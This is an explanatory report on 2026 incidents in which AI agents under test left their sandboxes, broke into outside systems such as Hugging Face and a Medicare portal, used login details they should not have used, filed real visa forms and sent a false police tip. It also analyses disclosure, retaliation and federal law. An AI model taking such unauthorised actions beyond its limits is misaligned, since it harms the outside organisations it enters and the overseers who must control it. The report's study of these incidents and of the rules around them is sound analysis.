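# Are AI developers punished for disclosing misbehaviour? Disclosure and federal AI regulation in the United States in 2026

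## What have AI developers disclosed, and what would count as retaliation for it?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. During 2026 these companies disclosed that their models had acted outside their instructions, in some cases inside other organisations' computer systems. Officials in several places reacted angrily, and investigations and lawsuits followed in the United States. A developer that finds another such event in its records therefore has to wonder whether disclosure will leave it worse off than a rival that keeps quiet.

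An incident is an event in which a model acted outside its instructions or limits, whether or not anyone outside the company came to harm. A developer makes a disclosure when it tells the public, an affected party or a government about an incident or a worrying test result. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, published voluntary guidance on a narrower category, the "control incident", together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The term covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the controls its operator put in place (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. The definition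 excludes events in which an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving. The guidance also has a category for near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one.

Most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 happened during training or testing. Developers test agents, which are models that have tools such as a web browser and work through many steps without a person directing each one. The tests run in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from everything else. To measure hacking ability, developers also switch off some of the safeguards in the customer versions, since these would hide what the model can do. If the sandbox isn't fully sealed, a capable model without those safeguards can reach real systems. The developer may honestly not know for months, because there are so many transcripts to check. Anthropic's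 first review of its cybersecurity tests covered about 141,000 transcripts, and its later search covered roughly 481 million, of which software flagged 9.2 million for closer reading.

### Four kinds of disclosure

The oldest kind of disclosure is a developer's publication of its own test findings, usually in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes how it performed and misbehaved in tests. At this stage, nobody outside the company has been harmed. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk assessment of two Claude models. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the company had found that in some settings the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, and it called the overall risk low but not negligible. Findings can also concern competitors' models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic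 ran simulations on models from six developers, including itself, looking for misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developer or user intended). A company may also report problems with a model it never released. OpenAI did so after it had to take an internal model offline while it built new safeguards, and its account was praised as candid in the newsletter thezvi.

A public incident report describes a real-world event, giving the date, the model involved and the consequence. It usually appears while the facts are still coming in, so it is less reliable than it looks. For example, on 30 July Anthropic reported three intrusions in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It argued that the events were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September,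 Anthropic had concluded instead that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own words. It had also missed a fourth intrusion because its first search had skipped a set of transcripts. Anthropic attributed both shortcomings partly to its wish to publish quickly. That explanation is plausible, but it also means the public first heard the account more flattering to the company.

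Notice to affected parties is a private message to whoever owns the system that the model interacted with, who may need to change passwords, check records or fix a vulnerability. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg reported in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that by late September OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities. OpenAI says that a notice does not by itself mean that a security incident took place.

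Reports to government go to an authority acting as a regulator or security service. In October Anthropic briefed the White House and the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI that President Trump had announced days earlier. When the affected party is itself a government body, as with the State Department or Australia's Medicare agency, one email serves as both a notice to the affected party and a report to government. A later section covers who is legally required to make reports to government.

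Developers themselves decide how to classify an event, and the classification affects how quickly anyone hears of it. OpenAI distinguished security incidents from "misalignment". According to SiliconANGLE, the company put the Hugging Face breach through its conventional incident process and disclosed it a day after identifying it. It treated some other model activity, on a wiki, as another instance of misalignment that its research publications had already covered. OpenAI has since said that it has "started to see misalignment cause new types of real-world impact", which makes the distinction hard to maintain, and the distinction matters little to the owner of a website affected by a model's behaviour.

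### The incidents and their dates

The best-known case concerns Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while pursuing their assigned tasks. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, that the company did not know which model had powered the agents, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. Three days later, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side. According to OpenAI's technical report on the case, it linked that activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then went public on 21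 July.

OpenAI had reason to worry before 19 July, when it noticed the activity that led it to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test, and the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

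An OpenAI agent looking up health spending figures during an evaluation entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal refused it some information, but it got in anyway. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had read non-public files and written files to an internal server, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). The portal holds aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government found evidence that patient records had leaked. OpenAI said it became aware of the incident in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, and it wrote to a public mailbox on 10 September. Albanese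 made the incident public in New York, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Two days after Albanese spoke, the activity of OpenAI's agents on US government websites became public. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported that agents had retrieved public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no access to non-public SEC information. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reported that OpenAI acknowledged an agent had used login details it should not have used in the Census case. OpenAI had contacted the agencies "in recent weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

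Transluce, an independent AI research lab, separately reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had made a crude and unsuccessful attempt to break into an Education Department website. OpenAI was still investigating, and the department found no effect on its systems. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account published on 30 September, described aggressive probing of many more federal and state sites. Transluce could not tie all of this activity to OpenAI, so developers that have said nothing may be responsible for some of it.

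Anthropic discovered its three intrusions of 30 July because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its own tests. A contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and models instructed to break into a fictional target broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case involving Claude on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

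Anthropic's October disclosure concerned milder conduct. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one. The State Department counted 20 visa applications, all incomplete, and processed none. Another model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where a spam filter stopped it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic left the outside bodies unnamed, at the request of some of them. The dates of the visa applications come from a single partisan outlet, PJ Media, whose *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official as saying that 19 date from August 2025 and one from May 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the police account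 of the tip.

Much less is on record about Google and Meta. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* lists Google and Meta among the developers that have disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems without authorisation. A dash in the table means that no date is established.

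| Incident | Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to those affected | Publication | First to make it public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July (the intrusion); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, not knowing whose model it was | Hugging Face; OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September | 23 September | Prime Minister Albanese | Information Age; Asianet Newsable; SBS News |
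| OpenAI agents at SEC and Census websites | Summer 2026 | During the review that followed the Hugging Face case | In the weeks before publication | 25 September | OpenAI and the press at about the same time | Huamani and Burke; Hindustan Times |
| Failed attempt on an Education Department website, apparently by OpenAI agents | Summer 2026 | OpenAI still investigating in late September | — | 25 September | Transluce, through the press | Huamani and Burke; Hindustan Times |
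| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July (one organisation still out of reach on 30 July) | 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August | Before publication | September | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude model submits 20 visa applications | August 2025 (19) and May 2026 (1) | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic without naming the agency; the press and the State Department gave the details | PJ Media; NDTV Profit |
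| Claude model sends false homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police and Anthropic, on the same day | Hindustan Times; NDTV Profit |
| Meta model hacks a company during a safety test | — | — | — | — | — | The Next Web |
| Google agents access outside systems without authorisation | — | — | — | — | — | Free Press Journal |

Developers were often not the first to disclose an incident. A victim revealed the Hugging Face intrusion, a head of government revealed the Medicare one, and outside researchers found the attempt on the Education Department. Calling all of 2026's revelations "voluntary disclosure" therefore gives the companies too much credit. The clear cases of a developer coming forward before anyone else knew are Anthropic's four intrusions and its visa applications, though Anthropic did not name the agency that received the applications.

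The other pattern is that most of the delay came before detection. The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine more to tell the police. Philadelphia's police department combined the two periods when it called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. A rule about prompt reporting does not address slow detection, which results from poor monitoring. Once a developer has detected an incident, however, slow notice is a choice. OpenAI's handling of the Medicare portal looks worst on this count. The company knew at some point in August and wrote on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly more than five weeks later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company works through its cases in order of severity and has not moved as fast as it would like.

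### Four tests for retaliation

Retaliation is an official act against a developer because it disclosed or spoke. Enforcement is an official act against a developer for conduct that allegedly breaks a law, however the authority learned of it. From outside they can look identical, since in both a company publishes a report and some weeks later a government lawyer writes to it. Four questions help to separate them:

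1. The act: did a public authority do something adverse to the developer?
2. The cause: did the disclosure trigger the act, or did the conduct?
3. The comparison: did the authority treat developers that stayed silent about similar conduct better?
4. The legal basis: did the act rest on a law or contract term that authorities ordinarily use in such cases?

An adverse act has to use public power to impose a burden on the developer. Lawsuits, fines, bans and cancelled contracts qualify. A compulsory demand for documents also qualifies, but it is a mild example because it takes money and attention to answer without deciding anything. The investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September is similarly mild. Criticism does not qualify. Albanese embarrassed OpenAI when he called the Medicare intrusion "obviously unacceptable", but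 his remark imposed no burden of this kind. Lost customers and a falling valuation do not qualify either, however damaging, because no official imposed them.

The hardest thing to establish is whether a disclosure caused an official to act, and timing is a poor guide. Officials often learn of an event from the disclosure, so any action they take will come after it, whether they object to the conduct or to the publicity. A more useful test is whether the same official would have acted if the same facts had come from the victim or a journalist. The table includes some real cases of this kind. Hugging Face went to law enforcement on or before 16 July, when OpenAI had not yet detected anything, so an investigation that grew out of that report would not be a response to OpenAI's disclosure. The wording of an official complaint also matters. An official who complains that a company told people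 too late is asking for more disclosure, and it would be odd to call that punishment for disclosing.

The comparison requires a developer that did something similar and said nothing. Such developers are hard to find because they become known only when a victim or an outside researcher exposes them, so work like Transluce's is useful here as well as for security. If the silent company is treated better, the authority may have known about both companies and spared the silent one, which points towards retaliation. Or it may have known only about the company that disclosed its conduct, in which case the unequal treatment comes from ignorance rather than ill will.

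An ordinary legal basis makes retaliation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Laws against entering other people's computers long predate AI agents, and an authority that applies one to an AI company as it would to anyone else is enforcing the law. However, an official can also use a valid law only against a company that embarrassed him. So when the legal basis looks sound, a judgment of retaliation depends more on how the authority treats others in similar cases. Suspicion is reasonable even without that comparison if the action has no recognisable legal basis.

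Retaliation requires both an act and a disclosure that caused it. The comparison and the legal basis are evidence about the cause, which outsiders can rarely observe directly.

In an invented case, a developer called Tern finds that its model booked 300 false appointments at a county hospital during a test. Tern tells the hospital within two days and publishes a report. Five weeks later, a federal department cancels a $40 million contract with Tern. In its letter to Tern, the department complains about the embarrassing report and never mentions the appointments. A rival called Larch had a model that did the same thing at another hospital, but that hospital exposed it and Larch refused to comment. The department left Larch's contract alone. On these facts, Tern has suffered retaliation. The cancellation is plainly an adverse act, and both the letter and the department's treatment of Larch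 suggest that the disclosure caused it. The contract gives the department a formal basis for cancelling at its convenience, but a clause that permits cancellation for any reason cannot show that the reason was proper.

Suppose instead that the department cancels both contracts under a security clause that it regularly invokes against contractors. This hurts Tern as much as before, but it is enforcement. The most troubling variation is one in which the department cancels Tern's contract under that clause and nobody ever finds out about Larch. No official has acted because Tern spoke; the department would have done the same if the hospital had complained. Yet Tern has lost $40 million that it might have kept by staying silent, and the managers of every other developer can see that. Losses like this, which follow disclosure without retaliation, need a different remedy from retaliation, because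 telling officials to behave better won't prevent losses that arise when they behave properly.

### Evidence and hostility

People often call it punishment for honesty when someone uses a company's disclosure against it in a legal dispute. As Hoefer explains, a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, relied on OpenAI's safety report to allege that the release of a coding model had broken California's AI safety law, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI rejected the group's reading of its safety commitments. The allegation was about missing safeguards, and the report only provided the evidence. A private group also cannot retaliate in the sense used here. An official plaintiff can, but quoting a disclosure shows where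 the plaintiff got its information and leaves open why it acted. This applies to the complaint that California's attorney general filed in November, which cites OpenAI's published findings, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

In October Anthropic filed papers to sell shares to the public, and warned in them that its statements on AI policy could lead to its being "disproportionately or selectively targeted" by government bodies. Rahman, in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*, notes that the risks listed include action against employees' visas. Companies list such risks to protect themselves against later claims by investors, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* rightly observes that the filing does not establish that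 any such action took place. The warning also concerns advocacy rather than disclosure. An official who punished Anthropic for its views on regulation would be retaliating, but other developers would learn nothing from the case about the consequences of reporting an incident.

An official who already dislikes a company may use its incident report as a reason to act against it, and this will look like punishment for reporting. A comparison with another company that reported a similar incident, but is on good terms with the same official, can help separate the two explanations. If the official leaves that company alone, hostility explains the action better than disclosure does. A comparison with a developer that reported nothing would not help.

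## What federal law binds a frontier AI developer at the end of 2026?

An official who acts against a developer can be enforcing the law only if a law applies to that developer. People often complain that the United States has no meaningful federal regulation of AI. Meaningful regulation here means a duty that binds the developer whether or not it agrees, an authority that can check compliance, and a penalty for failing to comply.

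By that standard, the complaint is right about rules made for frontier AI, but not about federal law as a whole. Congress has legislated on particular harms. In 2025, as National Law Review notes, it criminalized distributing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. It has passed no law on how developers must control their most capable models, and no White House order or framework now in force places a binding safety duty on those developers. Laws on consumer protection, computer crime and exports bind AI companies as they bind everyone else, but Congress wrote them for other problems, and they fit the incidents of 2026 poorly.

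### What the White House has issued

The federal government came closest to a binding rule in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only by using a power Congress has already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their safety test results, and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anyone who wilfully withheld information under the 1950 law risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

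President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that three days later he signed another order that made deregulation the priority. The revocation removed the only federal reporting duty written for frontier models, but that duty had no clause on incidents. It's unclear whether a developer whose model broke into another company's systems during a test would have had to mention it among the test results.

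Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones within 90 days. It also asked the FTC for a policy statement and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, for a proceeding on disclosure standards. States with onerous laws would lose access to some of the funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains.

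The agencies have carried out only part of this. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but by May the Commerce list, the FTC statement and the FCC proceeding had all stalled, National Law Review reports. The FTC voted on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed statement, which was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado replaced that law in May before any court had ruled. So the order has put pressure on states but has not established in court that a president can displace their laws. It creates no duties for developers and is intended to remove some existing ones.

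The National AI Policy Framework of March 2026 does not bind developers, because it only makes recommendations to Congress. The four-page document covers seven themes. It favours a single national standard and the use of existing agencies rather than a new AI regulator.

Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, a developer may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. One clause rules out reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The order is much milder than a rule the White House was reportedly considering in early May, after Anthropic previewed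 its Mythos model, whose hacking ability alarmed officials. That rule would have required developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required such clearance, because the order invokes no statute that would permit it.

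Officials turned the order into a detailed framework and presented it to the leading companies at the White House in August. They did not plan to publish it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). It was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Nolan's sources said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download.

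Some critics think the word "voluntary" is misleading. In June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted customers. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Two weeks earlier, the government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (discussed in a later section). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both episodes to argue that the June order really created an involuntary preapproval system. The Center for American Progress, a think tank from the other side of politics, reached much the same view of the August framework in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a pattern of case-by-case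 interventions without clear rules.

The framework is not meaningful regulation, even though these critics are probably right that a large developer can't comfortably refuse the White House. Only a small circle has seen the text, so the public cannot tell what a developer has agreed to or whether it has complied. Models are also submitted too late to address most of the incidents described in the previous section. Those happened during training or testing, but companies were reportedly told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible.

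Separate testing agreements cover some of that ground. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates models for national security risks with their developers' consent. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after Trump ordered agencies in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Its early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release, and it also works with Google DeepMind. But the Congressional Research Service points out that those early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. The office cannot require a company to submit a model, and it cannot fine a company whose model does badly.

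The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, comes closest in subject to the incidents of 2026. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
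- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The signatories met officials again on 3 December and set some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. As of 4 December, no deadline had passed, so compliance could not yet be checked. The accord carries no penalty for missing a deadline. Under the four layers, the auditor reports to the company's own board, which is a sensible way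 to run a company but provides weak public oversight.

### General laws that already apply

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter warns signatories that regulators and private parties may accuse them of unfair or deceptive practices if they break their commitments. A publicly traded company could also face SEC action if the gap between its promises and its conduct amounts to a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that would matter to investors. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to confirm that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

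The main law behind such warnings is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. The case would be simple if a developer advertised that outside auditors inspected its models every quarter when none ever had. National Law Review notes that the agency already applies consumer protection law to companies' claims about their AI, including claims about safety.

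A practice can be unfair whether or not the company has made any statement about it. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the agency to treat a hotel chain's poor data security as unfair after hackers had broken in three times. Another appeals court limited this approach in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). It threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable security programme, because the order didn't specify what the programme had to include. An FTC order telling a developer to keep its sandboxes "reasonably" sealed could fail for the same reason.

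The FTC has limited power to obtain money from a company under section 5. The Supreme Court decided in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency cannot recover consumers' losses when it goes straight to court for an injunction. It can seek refunds after winning a case before its own administrative judges, but only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation mainly when a company breaks a specific FTC rule or an order that already binds it. The FTC has no rule on the safety of frontier models, so a developer would usually receive an order for its first breach and face large fines only if it then violated that order. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

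The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. One of the Act's damage offences applies even if the intruder neither intended the damage nor was reckless about it, though the access itself must be intentional. Penalties under the Act include prison as well as fines.

That requirement is hard to apply when the intruder is an AI agent. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law places duties on persons, and agents aren't persons, so it is unclear how an agent could break the law. A company can be guilty of a crime through an employee who commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A prosecutor would therefore look for a human at the developer who intended the access.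 Courts accept some substitutes for actual knowledge, such as strongly suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation, but carelessness isn't enough.

Several of the 2026 incidents look like carelessness. Nolan relays a report that Irregular, an outside company, misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and accidentally gave the model internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular said the same type of error was behind the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July. In both cases people told a model to hack something, but as far as the public record shows, nobody meant it to hack a real company. A prosecutor would have a better case against a developer that had already discovered that its tests had accidental internet access and kept running them that way.

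The June executive order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions under this law and the laws on wire fraud and identity documents against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. That wording describes a criminal who uses an agent to attack a bank, but it poorly describes a developer whose agent left the sandbox without instructions. A determined prosecutor might still try to apply it to the developer.

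Officials can impose export controls before anything has gone wrong. The Commerce Department may require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or shares them with foreigners, and it can notify a single company by letter that a particular item needs one. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a minor news site, reports that the department used such a letter for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. Violations can bring large fines and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule the department issued on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. The controls govern who gets a technology, but they do not require a developer to keep its own model under control in the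 United States.

The table applies the three-part standard to each instrument.

| Instrument | Binding duty on developers | Authority that can check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order's reporting duty (revoked January 2025) | Yes, while in force: report training plans, security and test results | Commerce Department | Yes, under the Defense Production Act |
| Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws | None | None over developers | None for developers; states can lose broadband money |
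| National AI Policy Framework, March 2026 | None | None | None |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | None in law | Government reviewers, if the developer takes part | None in law |
| Testing agreements with the federal AI center | None that a developer hasn't agreed to | The center, within the access it is given | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | An auditor that the company hires | None directly; a broken promise may count as deception |
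| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Yes: no unfair or deceptive practices | FTC, which can compel documents and testimony | Orders; fines mainly for breaking a rule or an earlier order |
| Securities law | Yes: no material misstatements to investors | SEC | Yes |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes: no intentional unauthorised access | Justice Department | Fines and prison |
| Export controls | Yes: no unlicensed export of controlled items | Commerce Department | Fines and prison |

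### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

To bring a deception case over OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, the FTC would need a statement from OpenAI that the break-in contradicted. If OpenAI had told its customers that it tested dangerous models only in sealed environments, for example, the FTC could compare that claim with the company's own account of how the models got out.

An unfairness case would rest on the injury to Hugging Face and its users, who could hardly have protected themselves against another company's test. The FTC would have to show that the injury was substantial and, because the direct victim is a company, that it counted as an injury to consumers. The agency has treated businesses as consumers before, usually when they were someone's customers. If it won, it could order OpenAI to adopt specified controls and submit to outside audits for many years, with fines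 for each violation, but the order would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the access seems clearly unauthorised, but it seems unclear whether OpenAI intended it. The strongest fact for a prosecutor is that on-call staff advised, after the alert of 27 June, that the test need not stop. According to Nolan's summary of an account of their conference talk, OpenAI researchers have also traced the behaviour that led to the break-in back to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. But the researchers worked this out in August, which does not show that OpenAI knew it in May. The June alert was about a test, and it does not show that anyone knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's computers two weeks later. The public facts give only weak support for a criminal charge against OpenAI.

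Hugging Face could bring its own civil suit under the same law if it had lost at least $5,000 within a year. It would face the same question about whether the access was intentional, and it could not avoid that question by arguing that the model was badly designed, because the law excludes claims for negligent design of software. Since January, a defendant sued in California's courts over harm that an AI system allegedly caused cannot defend itself by saying that the system acted autonomously, National Law Review reports. That rule helps plaintiffs with claims under state law, but it doesn't establish the intent that the federal hacking law requires.

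Export controls are almost no help here. A model does not count as exported just because it reaches an American company's servers, and a licence requirement would have limited who could use the model but would not have made the test safer. The pre-release review would have come too late, and the accord did not yet exist.

### Is general law enough?

The March framework relies on existing agencies, and there are reasonable arguments for this. The duties not to deceive customers or break into computers apply whatever the technology, and they won't go out of date when developers change how they train models, as a threshold of 10^26 operations might. General law also lets a company choose its own safety methods and then holds it to what it said about them. States have similar consumer laws. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes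 how eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT was safe, without waiting for federal AI rules. The suits are at an early stage and their allegations are unproven, but they show that old statutes can apply to a new product.

The counterargument is that these laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt or misled. Section 5 also covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC could in theory act sooner, but it would have to learn about a private test and show that harm was likely, and the developer itself may not have noticed the problem. Private plaintiffs would find it even harder to act early. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. A safety rule for sandboxes would apply before the test began, but no federal law sets one. The October guidance on control incidents is voluntary.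 ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes its ten practices.

Relying on deception law also exposes developers that publish detailed safety commitments to more risk than those that promise little, because the FTC has more statements to test. Unfairness law partly offsets this because it can apply to a company that stays silent. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, the FTC found that a tractor maker had acted unfairly by failing to warn its customers adequately about a known fire hazard, even though it had not deceived them. A developer that knew its model was dangerous to customers and kept quiet could face a similar argument, but the argument is much weaker when the people at risk are strangers whose website a test agent happens to enter.

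On balance, general law deals adequately with a developer that lies about safety or deliberately hacks a rival. The disclosed incidents look more like carelessness by companies running dangerous tests, which federal law barely covers. Carelessness that injures someone is mostly a matter for state courts. At a bar association discussion in California, the new chief judge of the federal district that includes San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, asked whether Congress' "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts to work out how to regulate AI, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

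## Why has the United States passed no binding federal rules?

Several proposals in Congress in 2026 would have put binding duties on frontier developers, and the most detailed had sponsors from both parties. None had become law by 4 December. The White House did not want such rules, but in Congress the bills stalled mainly over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. The technology industry wanted federal rules to replace state ones, while many Democrats and AI safety groups wanted to keep the state rules and add federal ones. Neither side had the votes to pass its version.

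### The case against binding rules

In September 2026, Axios reported that President Trump had rejected calls for AI guardrails and said the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September, the day he signed the White House accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. These are claims about who should decide, and a person can accept them without believing that AI is harmless. A president can act within days and judge each model on its merits, which a statute can't do. But this protection depends on one person's attention and judgment, and developers can't plan around it.

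The administration's broader argument is that regulation could make the United States lose the AI race to China. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump describes a race with adversaries for supremacy and says American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it. On this view, American safety rules would protect nobody if a Chinese developer built the most capable systems first, because the dangerous model would not be American.

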